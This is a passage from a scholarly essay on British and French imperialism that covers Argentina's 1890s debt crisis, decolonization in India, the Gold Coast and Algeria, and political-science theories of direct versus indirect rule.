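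European central banks offered an emergency loan, but only if Argentina took no new loans for ten years and stopped issuing paper money. The government could accept, let the official banks close and go on paying its creditors, or keep the banks open and default. Juárez Celman's government chose to keep the banks open, whose depositors and borrowers were its own supporters and taxpayers. Ismail had made much the same choice in Egypt in 1879. An armed revolt failed in July, but Juárez Celman had lost the support of Congress and resigned on 6 August, and his vice-president, Carlos Pellegrini, succeeded him.

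Pellegrini wanted to pay, but interest on the debt came to 29 million paper pesos a year, and the government's total revenue was 73 million. Import duties supplied about two-thirds of that revenue, according to *Collision Course*, a later chapter of della Paolera and Taylor's book. In January 1891, a committee of London bankers under Lord Rothschild agreed to give creditors new bonds instead of interest for three years. The French and German banks had left the talks because they thought the terms too generous.

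Even so, the terms were hard on the official banks. Argentina had to cancel at least 15 million pesos of notes a year while the premium on gold stayed above 50 percent, so it could no longer print money for the banks. Depositors rushed to withdraw. The government tried to raise 100 million pesos through a "patriotic loan" but got only about 28 million in cash, and in April 1891 the official banks closed. A cartoon that month in the magazine *El Mosquito* showed Pellegrini and his finance minister chopping up benches marked with the banks' names for firewood while an Englishman supervised. The Spanish word *banco* means both "bench" and "bank".

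The 1891 settlement did not last because Argentina still could not afford the payments due later. In 1893 the finance minister, Juan José Romero, negotiated a new one. Creditors accepted less interest on most of the foreign debt for five years and no repayment of principal for ten. The agreement excluded provincial and city debts, and many holders of those debts waited until 1897 for a settlement. By then exports had recovered, and Argentina resumed full interest on the national debt a year early. It returned to the gold standard in 1899.

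Ferns credited this recovery to policies that Argentine governments designed and enforced. Flores Zendejas puts more weight on growing world trade and cheaper credit, which made it easier to pay debts and more rewarding to borrow again. The two explanations are compatible, though the second helps explain why the 1893 settlement held when a similar attempt had failed two years earlier.

### Salisbury declines to play Providence

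On 29 July 1891, three months after the official banks closed, the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, told an audience at the Mansion House in London that his government had been pressed to insist on the reform of Argentina's finances. It was not disposed "to encroach on the functions of Providence", in the words of a telegraphed report in a New Zealand newspaper, the Waikato Times' *General Outlook*. The report does not say who had pressed the government, though creditors are the obvious guess.

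Salisbury said that Britain would defend its own interests but would not meddle in other people's quarrels. According to The Spectator's *Lord Salisbury at the Mansion House*, he also mocked Canning and doubted whether Canning would still be so sure that statesmen could "safely undertake the part of Providence against despotisms". An after-dinner speech does not fully explain a government's reasons, but Salisbury knew from Egypt that financial reform in another country could end in occupation. He had been foreign secretary when the powers had Ismail removed in 1879, and by 1891 British troops had been in Cairo for nine years.

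His refusal was also normal policy. Flores Zendejas, like most historians of the subject, finds that Britain almost never intervened for bondholders. He examines twelve cases between 1870 and 1913 that other economists had described as defaults punished by military force or foreign financial control. Four were in Central America, where the United States had other interests, and another four involved bonds that London had not originally issued. That leaves four cases in a period with 39 defaults. Generalizing from Egypt therefore exaggerates how often an unpaid debt led to a takeover.

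Argentines could not be sure of this at the time. Some people in Buenos Aires feared during the 1890s that Britain would intervene, and this may have made governments there more eager to settle.

### Whether Britain "dealt the cards"

In 1992 Thompson concluded that Britain's informal empire in Argentina was a myth, a view he later softened. He reached this conclusion by asking how much indirect power Britain had, who gained from the trade, and whether Argentina's landed elite served Britain or itself. He found that Britain had no monopoly of trade or finance, that both countries gained, and that the landowners pursued their own interests.

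Hopkins (1994), in *Informal Empire in Argentina*, largely agreed about the years before 1870 but thought the tests unsuitable for the later period. The collaborators in Robinson's theory had always acted for their own reasons, so showing that Argentine landowners did the same does not refute him. An imperial power also does not have to win every dispute. Hopkins argued that Britain mainly wanted safe investments and regular debt payments. British firms lost business when an American company entered meat-packing in 1907, but new export markets also gave Argentina more money to pay British bondholders.

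Hopkins based his own case on Susan Strange's distinction between relational power, the ability to get somebody to do what they would not otherwise do, and structural power, the ability to set the rules within which others choose. Ferns was looking for relational power when he acquitted Britain. Strange traced structural power to control over credit, production, security, and knowledge and beliefs, but Hopkins examined only credit. London would lend to governments that honoured their debts and treated foreign investors well. Hopkins wrote that Argentina played its hand as well as it could, but "Britain dealt the cards". Argentina could haggle over a particular loan but could not change the conditions for lending, and when it looked for money in the United States in 1892, it found none.

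The relationship was unequal. In 1913 Britain accounted for about 28 percent of Argentina's foreign trade, and Argentina for less than 5 percent of Britain's. Foreigners, mostly British, owned about half of Argentina's fixed assets other than land by 1914. The crisis had increased their share, because the government sold state railways to raise money and the London and River Plate Bank took over much of the failed banks' business. The American consul in Buenos Aires reported that the British were involved in "everything, except politics", as closely as if the country were their colony.

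Hopkins is convincing about this inequality, but structural power is hard to test because it can explain almost any outcome. If Argentina pays, it has obeyed the rules, and if it defaults and gets better terms, it has bargained within them. He wrote that Britain lost nothing of real importance in the crisis, although bondholders went without part of their interest for five years. Flores Zendejas's evidence suggests that this kind of power had a limit, because the hope of new loans gave Argentina a strong reason to settle once investors were lending again, but a much weaker one in 1891, when they were not.

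Hopkins thought that Britain had reduced Argentina's sovereignty in finance, which he called informal imperialism. He did not call Argentina part of an informal empire, because that would require similar evidence about areas such as defence, foreign policy and education. The default counts as a breakdown under either term, because Argentina had agreed to pay and then stopped, as Egypt had in 1876.

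### Why there was no takeover

Gallagher and Robinson thought that people who lived by foreign trade would defend it in local politics without British prompting. Buenos Aires had many such people. Jones's *British overseas investment in the later 19th century, Argentina and South Africa* describes merchant communities that by the 1850s had ties of credit and marriage to their partners abroad, and whose members were often also bankers, landowners and politicians. Ranchers who exported wool, grain and meat had similar interests. These groups had not prevented the default, but they needed foreign credit and wanted it restored, so creditors could expect an Argentine government to negotiate.

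The Argentine government could also carry out what it agreed to. The revolt of 1890 failed, but the president fell, and his vice-president took office and went on collecting taxes. The change of president restored enough of the local bargain for the state to keep working. In Egypt, Tewfik was willing to pay but had lost control of his army. This is probably the most important difference between the two cases, because it meant that lower interest payments could solve the creditors' problem in Argentina. Egypt's settlement of 1880 had also lowered the interest, but the army revolted a year later.

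Argentina's size mattered more than its distance in keeping Britain from annexing it. Argentina was over ten times as large as Britain and had already defeated one British army. Distance had not stopped Britain from taking the Falkland Islands, which Argentina claimed, in 1833, or from fighting long wars in South Africa and New Zealand. Argentina also lay on no route to India, so Britain had no strategic reason to accept the expense of annexation.

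The United States declared in the Monroe Doctrine of 1823 that it opposed new European colonies in the Americas. It did nothing effective about the blockade of 1845, but by the end of the century European governments had to take its objections seriously. They could still use force over debts, as Britain, Germany and Italy did when they blockaded Venezuela in December 1902. Argentina's foreign minister, Luis María Drago, protested to Washington that a public debt could not justify armed intervention or the occupation of American territory. Washington tolerated the blockade on the understanding that nobody would take land. American opposition therefore made annexation much less likely but did not rule out coercion, and it cannot explain why Britain used neither against Argentina in 1891.

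### Beef quotas and the sale of the railways

Argentina's exporters faced a new threat in 1932, when Britain agreed to favour food from its own empire. Vice-President Julio Roca, the former president's son, went to London to protect the beef trade. Under the agreement of May 1933, Britain promised to keep buying chilled beef at close to the previous year's level. In return Argentina cut duties on British goods, kept coal duty-free, reserved its sterling earnings for payments to Britain and promised "benevolent treatment" for British companies. Foreign-owned packing houses kept 85 percent of the beef quota.

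Argentine nationalists called the agreement a surrender. It is also some of the best evidence for structural power, because Britain had changed the rules of its market and Argentina made concessions to secure access under the new rules. But Britain had not threatened force, and the ranchers whose income the agreement protected were powerful in the government that signed it.

The Second World War reversed the financial relationship. Britain bought Argentine food largely on credit and ended the war owing Argentina a large sum in sterling. Britain could not afford to let Argentina spend this money freely. President Juan Perón's government wanted the British-owned railways, which had been making poor profits since the 1930s. It agreed in 1947 to buy them for £150 million and took possession on 1 March 1948, paying with money Argentina had earned by selling food to Britain.

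## Decolonization: how the bargains were withdrawn

Britain gave up India in 1947, the year Argentina agreed to buy its British-owned railways. Most of Britain's African colonies became independent between 1957 and the mid-1960s. Robinson thought his theory of collaboration could explain these departures as well as the original takeovers.

In Robinson's account, nationalists gradually won over the local people on whom a colonial government depended, and its rule ended once it had nobody left to work with. Brewer, in *Marxist Theories of Imperialism*, reports that Robinson dated the breakdown to the years after 1940 and found it at all three levels of contract. Nationalist movements were growing, Europe had lost power to the United States and the Soviet Union, and empire had become too expensive.

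A failure of collaboration brought British troops into Cairo in 1882, yet a similar failure is supposed to have made them leave Delhi in 1947. Part of the reason for the difference is that a colonial government had already used its strongest remedy by taking over. If the partners it chose afterwards failed too, it had no stronger form of control to try. Whether it then bargained, fought or left depended on money, soldiers and foreign opinion as well as on local politics.

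### Why busier governments lost their chiefs

Before the Second World War, the typical British colony in Africa did little beyond keeping order, collecting taxes and raising labour. Darwin (2025), in *The Late Colonial State Revisited*, explains that these colonies could not afford to do more, so they made bargains with local "big men" and mostly left them alone. After 1945 Britain needed its colonies to produce more, and it sent out so many agronomists, vets and other experts that historians call the period a "second colonial occupation".

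This put chiefs in a difficult position. A chief who collected a modest tax and otherwise let people farm as they liked could usually keep their respect. When officials told him to make people cull cattle, dig terraces or cut down diseased trees, he had to enforce rules his people had never accepted. If he held back, officials treated him as an obstacle to progress. Officials were also reforming local government to reduce chiefs' power and bring in more "forward-looking" allies. Meanwhile, the government controlled export crop prices, so farmers felt they were paying for a programme they had not wanted.

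A more active central government also gave scattered complaints a common target. A farmer angry about cattle rules and a docker angry about wages had little reason to cooperate while each dealt with a different local authority. Once both could blame the government in the capital, a single party could represent them.

Bührer and colleagues argue that colonial states began to lose touch with their subjects earlier, in the late nineteenth century, when bureaucracies replaced chiefs, and that this was one of the main causes of decolonization. That is hard to reconcile with French West Africa, which still had tens of thousands of chiefs in the late 1930s, so Darwin's later date fits Africa better.

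Chiefs did not always lose from the change. Brewer summarises a study of central Kenya by the political scientist Colin Leys, which traced a class of people who had accumulated land and livestock before the British came. The British made them chiefs. They invested in education and trade, gained a dominant position in the nationalist movement, and led the country at independence.

Colonial officials also lost some of their freedom to bargain. Governors had once adjusted policy to keep important local groups content, and London had mostly let them. By the 1950s, according to Darwin, governors could not find new allies, punish enemies or reward friends without approval from above. Few could use force instead. Britain sent large numbers of troops to Malaya, Kenya and Cyprus, but the usual garrison of Nyasaland, now Malawi, was one battalion and a police force, both overwhelmingly African.

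### India: ministers, rebels and civil servants

In India Britain had tried to find new collaborators through elections. It gave elected Indian ministers wide powers in the provinces in 1919 and put them in charge of provincial governments in 1937. Gallagher argued in *Congress in Decline* that Britain did not plan either reform as a step towards leaving. Britain increased its powers at the centre and drew Indian politics into the provinces. The larger electorate also gave it new collaborators, who were valuable for "their mastery of vote-gathering".

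The Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, had demanded complete independence since 1930. At meetings across India, its supporters read out a pledge accusing the British government of basing itself "on the exploitation of the masses" (quoted in *Myths of Continuity and European Exceptionalism*). Jawaharlal Nehru, one of the party's leaders, wanted it to boycott the 1937 elections. Many of his colleagues also suspected that governing provinces would divide the party and delay independence.

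Congress took part anyway, winning 711 of the 1,585 provincial seats and coming to govern eight of the eleven provinces. For two years its ministers collected taxes and kept order under British governors. In return they gained offices, patronage and a chance to carry out some of their programme. By letting Congress show that it could win elections and govern, Britain also strengthened the party that would later withdraw its cooperation.

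In September 1939 the viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, declared India at war without consulting its politicians. Congress asked for a promise of independence, did not get one, and told its ministries to resign that autumn. British governors took over their provinces and ran them with civil servants. Britain had lost its most popular partner but still had others. Elected ministries in Punjab and Bengal stayed in office, the princes supported the war, and more than two million Indians volunteered for the army.

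Japan's conquest of Burma in 1942 badly damaged British prestige. Perhaps 140,000 refugees struggled over the mountains towards India, and at least 50,000 of them died. In August Congress called on Britain to quit India, and the government arrested the Congress leaders within hours. Crowds then cut railway and telegraph lines and attacked police stations, especially in Bihar and the neighbouring districts of the United Provinces. The army used more than fifty battalions to suppress the rising. Britain could still hold India by force in 1942, but only because Indian soldiers and policemen obeyed and the war had already brought a large army into the country.

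The number of Britons in the senior administration was falling at the same time. David Potter's *Manpower Shortage and the End of Colonialism* (1973) gives figures for the Indian Civil Service, the small elite that ran the districts. In 1939 it had 599 Europeans and 587 Indians. In 1941 it had 585 Europeans and 617 Indians, and could recruit only four Britons that year. Estimates of the number of Britons left by 1947 range from about 300 to 608.

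The government resisted this decline. Hansard (1946) records a minister telling the House of Commons that March that Britain was still recruiting, partly to "maintain the administrative machine" until it handed over responsibility. But most of the few Europeans it appointed after the war never took up their posts. The shortage arose partly because people expected British rule to end, and few wanted to start a career that might last two years. The shortage then made it harder for Britain to stay. Indian officials also had to think about their futures, because magistrates who had jailed Congress politicians in 1942 might soon be working for them.

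By early 1946 Britain could no longer count on Indian forces to put down another rising. Sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied that February, and many civilians demonstrated in their support. A year later the prime minister, Clement Attlee, announced that Britain would leave by June 1948, and the new viceroy, Lord Mountbatten, brought the date forward to August 1947. Congress and the Muslim League could not agree on a single state, and the partition into India and Pakistan led to mass killing of religious minorities on both sides of the new border.

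Robinson's theory describes quite well how Britain lost the cooperation of Congress and, later, confidence in the armed forces. It fits the princes less well. Britain had promised to preserve them after it returned to indirect rule in 1858, and they had not deserted it, but in 1947 it ended its treaties with them and left them to negotiate with much stronger neighbours. Hyderabad, which had survived Dalhousie's annexations, tried to become independent, and the Indian army took it over in September 1948.

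### The Gold Coast: a prisoner becomes a partner

In the Gold Coast, now Ghana, Britain still governed largely through chiefs in 1948. Cocoa farmers resented a campaign to cut down virus-infected trees, and a government marketing board kept much of what their crop earned. Townspeople complained about the cost of imported goods. Not all chiefs reliably served the government, and that January an Accra chief, Nii Kwabena Bonne, organised a boycott of foreign shops.

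On 28 February police fired on former soldiers marching to the governor's residence, killing three. Riots spread to other towns and brought the death toll to 29. The government detained six leaders of the main nationalist party, which lawyers and businessmen dominated. The six included the party's secretary, Kwame Nkrumah, who had recently returned from studying in the United States and Britain.

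The British then looked for new partners among established figures. They appointed a committee of prominent Africans to draft a constitution and left Nkrumah out. In 1949 Nkrumah founded the Convention People's Party, which appealed to clerks, teachers, market traders, unemployed school-leavers and ex-soldiers. He called for strikes and boycotts in January 1950 and went to prison for it.

In February 1951, in the first elections under the new constitution, Nkrumah's party won 34 of the 38 seats that ordinary voters filled, directly or through electors. Nkrumah himself won in Accra while in prison. Councils of chiefs chose almost as many members of the assembly, but the governor, Charles Arden-Clarke, could see that Nkrumah's party had popular support. He released Nkrumah and asked him to lead the government's business in the assembly.

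Both men made concessions. Nkrumah had condemned the constitution as a fraud but agreed to work within it, with British officials still in charge of defence, finance and justice. Arden-Clarke gave ministries to people his own courts had recently convicted. The arrangement kept the colony quiet for the British and gave Nkrumah's supporters offices and the prospect of self-government. Nkrumah became prime minister in 1952, and from 1954 his cabinet was entirely African.

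The new government continued the British policy of reducing chiefs' power. Elected members came to dominate local councils, and in 1954 the chiefs lost their seats in the assembly. When the government fixed the cocoa price well below the world price that year, farmers and chiefs in the inland region of Asante formed their own movement and demanded a federation. The British considered a federal structure late in the process, but they insisted on another election in 1956. Nkrumah won it, and the country became independent on 6 March 1957.

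Britain lost the support of one set of collaborators here in 1948 and found a much better set under Nkrumah in 1951, so it did not quite run out of them. But by this stage most of the people who could keep order for Britain wanted it to leave. Nkrumah's bargain with his followers required him to deliver independence. If he had settled for less, they would probably have found another leader, and he would have been no more use to Britain than the lawyers he had replaced.

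### Algeria: collaborators with a veto

Robinson called settlers ideal collaborators, but in Algeria they prevented France from finding any others. About a million Europeans lived there in 1954, alongside about 8.5 million Muslims. France treated northern Algeria as part of its own territory, and the settlers elected members of the parliament in Paris.

In 1936 the French government proposed giving full voting rights to a little over 20,000 Algerian Muslims. Settler mayors threatened to resign together, and the bill never came to a vote. A 1947 law created an Algerian assembly, with half the members elected by Europeans and half by the much larger Muslim electorate, but officials then rigged the Muslim vote. Politicians who wanted to work with France therefore had no reforms to show their supporters. Ferhat Abbas, who had argued in the 1930s for equality within France, joined the armed independence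 movement in 1956, two years into its revolt.

Cooper (2025) writes in *Decolonizing Decolonization* that "die-hard opposition" from the settlers and their allies in France blocked a more inclusive settlement and prepared the way for the war. A comparison with Algeria's neighbours supports this. Morocco and Tunisia also had many settlers, but both were protectorates with rulers of their own. France could negotiate with those rulers and the nationalist parties, and it ended both protectorates in 1956. In February of that year, a settler crowd in Algiers pelted the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, with tomatoes, and he dropped the reforming governor he had just appointed. In May 1958 settlers and army officers in Algiers helped bring down the Fourth Republic.

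Charles de Gaulle, who returned to power as a result, eventually negotiated independence in 1962, after part of the army had rebelled against him. Most of the settlers fled. They had fought so hard for French rule because, unlike Muslim politicians, who could hope to prosper after independence, they expected to lose their land, their votes and perhaps their safety. A similar minority in Hawaii had asked for annexation for much the same reason.

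Settlers could also delay independence in British colonies. *Independence on a Silver Platter* (Zeleza, 1986) points out that Britain sent 50,000 troops against the Mau Mau revolt in Kenya. Britain later arranged for Africans to buy European farms at full value, which allowed settlers to sell and leave, and created a class of African landowners with an interest in good relations. The Algerian war frightened other governments into moving faster. *The Politics of Consensual Decolonization* (Wasserman) quotes Frantz Fanon, a theorist of the Algerian revolution, mocking them for rushing to free the Congo "before it turns into another Algeria".

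### The people whom bargains leave out

Robinson wrote mainly about bargains between leaders, and the Indian historian Ranajit Guha objected to this way of writing history. In 1982 he and eight younger scholars began a series called Subaltern Studies (Chakrabarty, *Subaltern Studies and Postcolonial Historiography*, 2000). "Subaltern" means of inferior rank, and the series was about peasants, workers and others whom historians of India had treated as followers.

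In the opening statement of *Subaltern Studies I*, Guha (1982) attacked historians who described Indian nationalism as a contest between the British and educated Indians for wealth, power and prestige. He thought the patriotic version, in which noble leaders brought the people to freedom, was just as bad. Neither account could explain why huge numbers of people sometimes acted without their leaders or against those leaders' wishes. Elite politicians recruited supporters from the top down, through parties and patrons. Throughout the colonial period, peasants and workers organised through kinship, locality and class, often more violently.

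The 1942 rising is one of Guha's examples, and a strong one. The government had locked up the Congress leaders before the worst of the violence, so the crowds in Bihar were not following their instructions. The Gold Coast riots also came before Nkrumah's party existed. In both cases popular action changed what the British thought they could get from a bargain with politicians.

Robinson's contract between collaborators and their subjects accounts for such events only as a failure by leaders to deliver their followers, and he says little about what the followers wanted. Guha conceded that popular movements were too local and divided to win national liberation alone, and that many uprisings "waited in vain for a leadership". Much of Robinson's theory therefore still holds. Popular revolt helps to explain why collaborators could no longer keep order, but who received power depended partly on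 how the parties were organised.

### War, money and the United States

As with the partition of Africa, local politics alone cannot easily explain why so much happened within about twenty years. The Second World War was a common cause. Indian taxpayers had long paid for an army that Britain used across Asia. Under a wartime agreement, Britain paid for much of India's military effort, largely on credit, and ended the war owing India about £1.3 billion. India had become more expensive to hold just as Britain was borrowing heavily from the United States.

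The Cold War also made colonial rule a concern for other governments, which had rarely made an issue of a colony's status before 1939. According to Darwin, Washington in particular believed that nationalists who received power from the West would prefer Western help to communism, while repression might drive them towards communism. For Britain, which still wanted influence around the world, repression had become too politically damaging. Darwin thinks the most plausible explanation for decolonization is the way nationalist resistance, politics in Europe and international pressure affected one another. That seems right, because debt and American pressure explain the general timing but not why Ghana became independent in 1957 and Algeria in 1962.

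Some historians have given British planners more credit. Robinson and the American historian William Roger Louis, whom Zeleza quotes, argued that dependence on the United States from 1941 led officials to plan for African independence, and that the plans were ready by 1947. They denied that "fear of black freedom fighters" had persuaded Britain to do this. Zeleza called it folly to attribute such momentous events to a change of heart among imperial rulers. He also noted that the argument, like Robinson and Gallagher's account of the partition, rested on the thinking of a few officials. Events in the Gold Coast support Zeleza's view, because the 1946 constitution there still relied heavily on chiefs and the British replaced it only after the riots.

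In "The Imperialism of Decolonization" (1994), a title that deliberately recalls the article of 1953, Louis and Robinson argued that Britain gave up ruling colonies to keep influence over them, with American support. American leaders had criticised the British Empire during the Second World War, but once the Cold War began they found it useful and helped to pay for it. The later part of the argument, as *The colonial and postcolonial state* summarises it, is that the United States, working with Britain, pursued informal empire after decolonization.

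The Suez crisis of 1956 shows how unequal Britain's partnership with the United States was. Egypt nationalised the canal company that July. In the autumn Britain tried to recover its influence by invading with France, without the consent of its main backer, the United States. Washington refused to support the pound until British troops withdrew, and Britain gave way. In Louis and Robinson's account, Britain then worked more closely with Washington and moved faster towards independence in Africa, hoping to hand power to friendly governments while such governments were still available.

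### Whether influence followed rule

The 1994 argument describes what Britain wanted, which it did not always get. Egypt between the wars fits the argument best. After a revolt in 1919 and two years of non-cooperation, Britain declared the country independent in 1922 but kept a garrison in Cairo and control over the canal and foreign policy. In 1935 the British high commissioner, Miles Lampson, warned the king that he would lose his throne if the government was unfriendly, and according to Darwin the king replied, "J'accepte".

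Few governments after 1945 were so obedient. India joined neither side in the Cold War and condemned the Suez invasion. Ghana kept a British general at the head of its army until Nkrumah dismissed him in 1961. Nkrumah also accepted Soviet aid while using American and British loans to build a dam on the Volta. Algeria let France keep military bases and test atomic weapons for a few years, then nationalised much of the French oil industry in Algeria in 1971. France kept more influence in some of its former West and Central African colonies, which used a currency tied to the franc. In 1964 French troops restored the president of Gabon after a coup.

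Nkrumah popularised the term "neocolonialism" for this kind of continued control in his book *Neo-Colonialism* (1965). The South African writer Ruth First, who studied the military coups of the 1960s, also found "continuity between the old dependence and the new", because new governments had inherited colonial armies and methods of administration. Cooper accepts that Western states and companies kept great economic power but thinks that people who use the term "neocolonialism" assume the answer before asking what changed. African governments could choose among foreign patrons, especially during the Cold War. Many of their rulers lived off customs duties, aid and investment contracts, so they had their own reasons to keep foreign connections open.

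Emmanuel observed in *White Settler Colonialism and the Myth of Investment Imperialism* that the great colonial empires broke up without markedly impoverishing the countries that had owned them. This suggests that those countries had not needed formal rule to stay rich, but it does not show whether they controlled the new governments.

Influence often passed to someone other than the former colonial power. When African governments fell into debt after the recession of the 1970s, the International Monetary Fund and other lenders made cuts in social spending a condition of new loans. Their power over budgets resembled that of Egypt's creditors a century earlier, though no single European government held it and no army enforced the terms.

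## What formal and informal control cost: theories of international hierarchy

By 1947 India had become more expensive for Britain to hold, and expense mattered in most of the other cases too. Historians usually weigh such costs case by case, but some political scientists and economists have tried to state in general terms when a dominant state does better to rule another country itself and when it does better to work through someone else.

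### The price of trusting a partner

In *Anarchy, hierarchy, and the variety of international relations* (1996), the American political scientist David Lake placed security relations between states on a continuum from alliances to empires. A relationship's place depends on who has the rights of residual control, meaning the right to decide whatever an agreement leaves open. Two allies may promise to defend each other, but each still decides how to tax its people and whom to trade with. In an empire, the metropole can decide these things for both itself and the subordinate state.

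Lake took the idea from the economics of firms. A car maker can buy its parts from an independent supplier or buy the supplier itself. An independent supplier may raise its prices once the car maker depends on it. If the car maker owns the supplier, it avoids that danger but has to manage another factory.

Between states, the danger is opportunism, a partner's use of its freedom of action against the interests of the dominant power. It might seek closer ties with a rival, for example, or start a war and expect help. The expected losses from opportunism fall as the relationship becomes more hierarchical, because the partner has less freedom to misuse. But the dominant power then pays more in governance costs, the expense of running or supervising the other country, such as garrisons and officials. In Lake's theory, the dominant state picks the form of control that minimizes the sum of expected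 losses and governance costs. That may well be an intermediate form, such as a protectorate, if control of foreign relations removes the worst danger and the local ruler can run everything else more cheaply.

Lake illustrated the theory with the two blocs that formed in Europe after 1945. According to Wikisum's summary of *Anarchy, hierarchy, and the variety of international relations*, the Soviet Union faced a high risk of opportunism from its partners in Eastern Europe, because they generally feared it more than they feared the West. Its governance costs were fairly low, since its army had established control while fighting Germany, and until 1956 it extracted considerable resources from the region. The Soviet Union therefore chose an informal empire, and the United States chose a looser alliance with Western Europe.

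The comparison is plausible, but it is easy to apply the theory circularly, by inferring from a state's choice of an alliance that governing its partner must have been costly. The Soviet example is less open to this problem than most, because the army's position in 1945 is evidence about costs that doesn't depend on what Moscow did next.

### When takeover pays: an illustration

An example with invented numbers shows how the two costs interact. Suppose control of a country is worth 100 a year to an outside power, which can pay a collaborator 10 a year to deliver what it wants. The collaborator fails with probability *p*, in which case the outside power loses 60. Informal control therefore yields 90 − 60*p* on average. Direct rule always delivers the 100 but costs *G* to run, so it yields 100 − *G*.

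The outside power gains from takeover when 100 − *G* is greater than 90 − 60*p*, or when *p* is greater than (*G* − 10)/60. If direct rule costs 50, the threshold is 2/3, so the outside power does better to keep a collaborator who fails in three years out of five. If direct rule costs 70, the threshold is 1, so takeover leaves the outside power no better off even when the collaborator is certain to fail.

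| | Chance of failure (*p*) | Cost of direct rule (*G*) | Informal control yields | Direct rule yields | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 50 | 60 | 50 | Informal control |
| The collaborator becomes less reliable | 0.8 | 50 | 42 | 50 | Direct rule |
| Direct rule becomes cheaper | 0.5 | 35 | 60 | 65 | Direct rule |
| The collaborator is unreliable, but direct rule is expensive | 0.8 | 70 | 42 | 30 | Informal control |

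The second row is Robinson's explanation of takeover. In the third row, the collaborator is as reliable as at the start but loses his position because ruling without him has become cheaper. The last row shows why an empire might give up direct rule. A power that took over when *G* was 50 would do better to return to informal control once *G* had risen to 70, even though its old collaborator is no more reliable than before.

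The value of the country, 100, does not affect the comparison because the outside power gets it either way. In this calculation, a rich country is therefore a more tempting target only if the outside power also loses more when the collaborator fails. If that loss rises from 60 to 90, and direct rule still costs 50, the threshold falls from 2/3 to 4/9.

The calculation also leaves out the cost of switching. In the second row, direct rule is better by only 8 a year, so if conquest costs 40, the outside power needs five years to recover the expense. A cautious government would wait for a wider gap before it invaded. Once it had paid for the conquest, however, it might stay even if conquering the country would no longer be worth the expense.

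### Collaborators who make themselves unnecessary

Direct rule can become cheaper for reasons unrelated to the collaborator. Britain could govern Awadh more cheaply once it held the surrounding districts, and the Soviet army was already in Eastern Europe when the Second World War ended. A collaborator who does his job well may also lower the cost of replacing him with direct rule.

The best evidence for this comes from villages in eastern Congo, a much smaller setting than an empire. *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule* (2011) points out that the choice between direct and indirect rule also arises between kings and their principalities, or between national and regional governments. Armed groups in eastern Congo face it when they take control of a village that already has a chief. The working paper *Indirect rule* introduced the data, which cover the histories of 306 chiefs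 and 256 episodes in which armed groups governed or taxed one of 106 villages.

The group was more likely to rule through the chief where he was powerful, but it ruled more directly the longer it stayed. In *On the Origins of Direct Rule*, Henn, Marchais and colleagues (2024) explain that the chief's efforts to legitimize the group helped it to rule directly. The group began to collect more taxes itself, on top of those the chief collected for it, and replaced him as village judge. Henn, Marchais and colleagues suggest that rulers use indirect rule temporarily, while they lack local knowledge or legitimacy, and end it once they have learned enough to do without local elites.

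This is an alternative to Robinson's account, because takeover here follows successful collaboration. But it probably does not hold for empires in general. An armed group can learn within a few years who owes what in a village. The French in West Africa and the British in princely India had decades to learn about the societies they ruled, but did not find it cheaper to replace the chiefs and princes. When the British tried to do without the great landholders of Awadh, the rising of 1857 showed that they had underestimated the cost.

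The cost of formal rule can also rise. The economists Grossman and Iyigun built a model of colonial investment to explain why many colonies that were profitable at first later became unprofitable, and why their rulers abandoned them. In the illustration, a government whose costs rise goes back to paying a collaborator. Britain tried something like this in Africa when it handed power to governments it hoped would be friendly. The calculation holds only if a collaborator is still available on the old terms. By then this was often untrue, because colonial rule had changed who held power locally.

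### Mines, factories and loans

The loss from a collaborator's failure depends partly on what foreigners own in the country. The American political scientist Jeffry Frieden argued in *International investment and colonial control* (1994) that some kinds of investment were more likely than others to accompany colonial rule. He compared investments by how easily the host government could seize the profits and whether one foreign power could protect them by itself.

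A copper mine or a plantation is attractive to seize because its output is worth nearly as much to a new owner as to the old one. A large manufacturer's foreign factory is worth less to whoever seizes it, because it needs the parent company's parts, designs and brand. Frieden remarked that a government that seized a Ford plant could try to sell it back to Ford, but few companies would buy back a factory that might be seized again. A mining company therefore had more to gain than a manufacturer from a colonial government that would protect its property.

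Loans to governments raise a different problem, because a defaulting government suffers only if nobody else will lend to it. Creditors from several countries therefore have to refuse new loans together, and a single lender who doesn't can make the effort fail. Annexation by one power does little to solve this. Argentina's lenders had the same problem after 1885, when rival banks kept lending.

French business behaved roughly as Frieden would expect. According to research he cites, bankers supported cooperation between the powers in China, Morocco and the Ottoman Empire, while mining interests wanted a French protectorate in Morocco. Figures on later seizures of foreign companies also give his theory some support. Using a study of 76 countries, Frieden found that mines, oil wells and similar businesses made up 59 percent of seizures by the governments that seized companies most selectively.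 Oil fits the theory less neatly, because another study found that between 1956 and 1972 governments nationalised less oil investment than its share of foreign property would suggest, although it ought to be easy to seize. They nationalised most of it in the next three years, so something besides the type of property must have affected the timing.

The law professor Jason Yackee disputes Frieden's claim that colonialism served to protect the metropole's investments from seizure, in a paper introduced by Legal History Blog's *Yackee on Colonialism, Foreign Investment and the Frieden Thesis* (2022). Frieden himself acknowledged that the type of investment probably varied with a country's level of economic development. Mines and plantations tended to be in poorer countries, whose governments were also easier to conquer, so a link between mining and colonial rule does not prove that investors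 needed colonial protection.

The theory fits some cases in this history better than others. It fits Hawaii, where the owners of sugar plantations sought annexation partly to keep what they had. It fits Egypt only up to 1882, when Britain invaded alone after the powers had acted together over the Egyptian government's debt for six years.

### Paying one side to govern

Lake later turned from comparing alliances with empires to asking how influence works inside the weaker country. In *Indirect Rule* (2024), the dominant state supports a local group that already wants roughly similar policies but can't get them adopted without help. In exchange, the group adopts policies that the dominant state prefers. This resembles Robinson's collaborative bargain, but Lake pays more attention to the local opponents whom the support helps the group defeat.

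Lake presented the reasoning as a small model in *How to Run an Empire* (2020). Policy lies on a line from 0 to 1. The opposition wants 0, the dominant state wants 1, and the allied group wants something in between. Lake distinguished three ways the outcome can come about.

- Under domestic rule, the dominant state stays out. Policy depends on how much effort the allied group makes, multiplied by the competence of its leader.
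- Under indirect rule, the dominant state adds its own support to the group's effort. Some of this pays for suppressing the opposition, and some is a payment for further concessions. The leader's competence multiplies the total, so support for a poor leader achieves less.
- Under coercion, the dominant state threatens war. The local government offers just enough to make peace more attractive than fighting, so the offer has to be better when the dominant state is likely to win and could fight cheaply.

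If the local group is powerful and ably led, and already wants what the dominant state wants, domestic rule is likely. This closely matches what Attard and Ferns thought had happened in Argentina. Lake expected indirect rule where more was at stake and the local group was cheap to support. He applied the theory to American policy in three regions, though he called the Middle Eastern case tentative.

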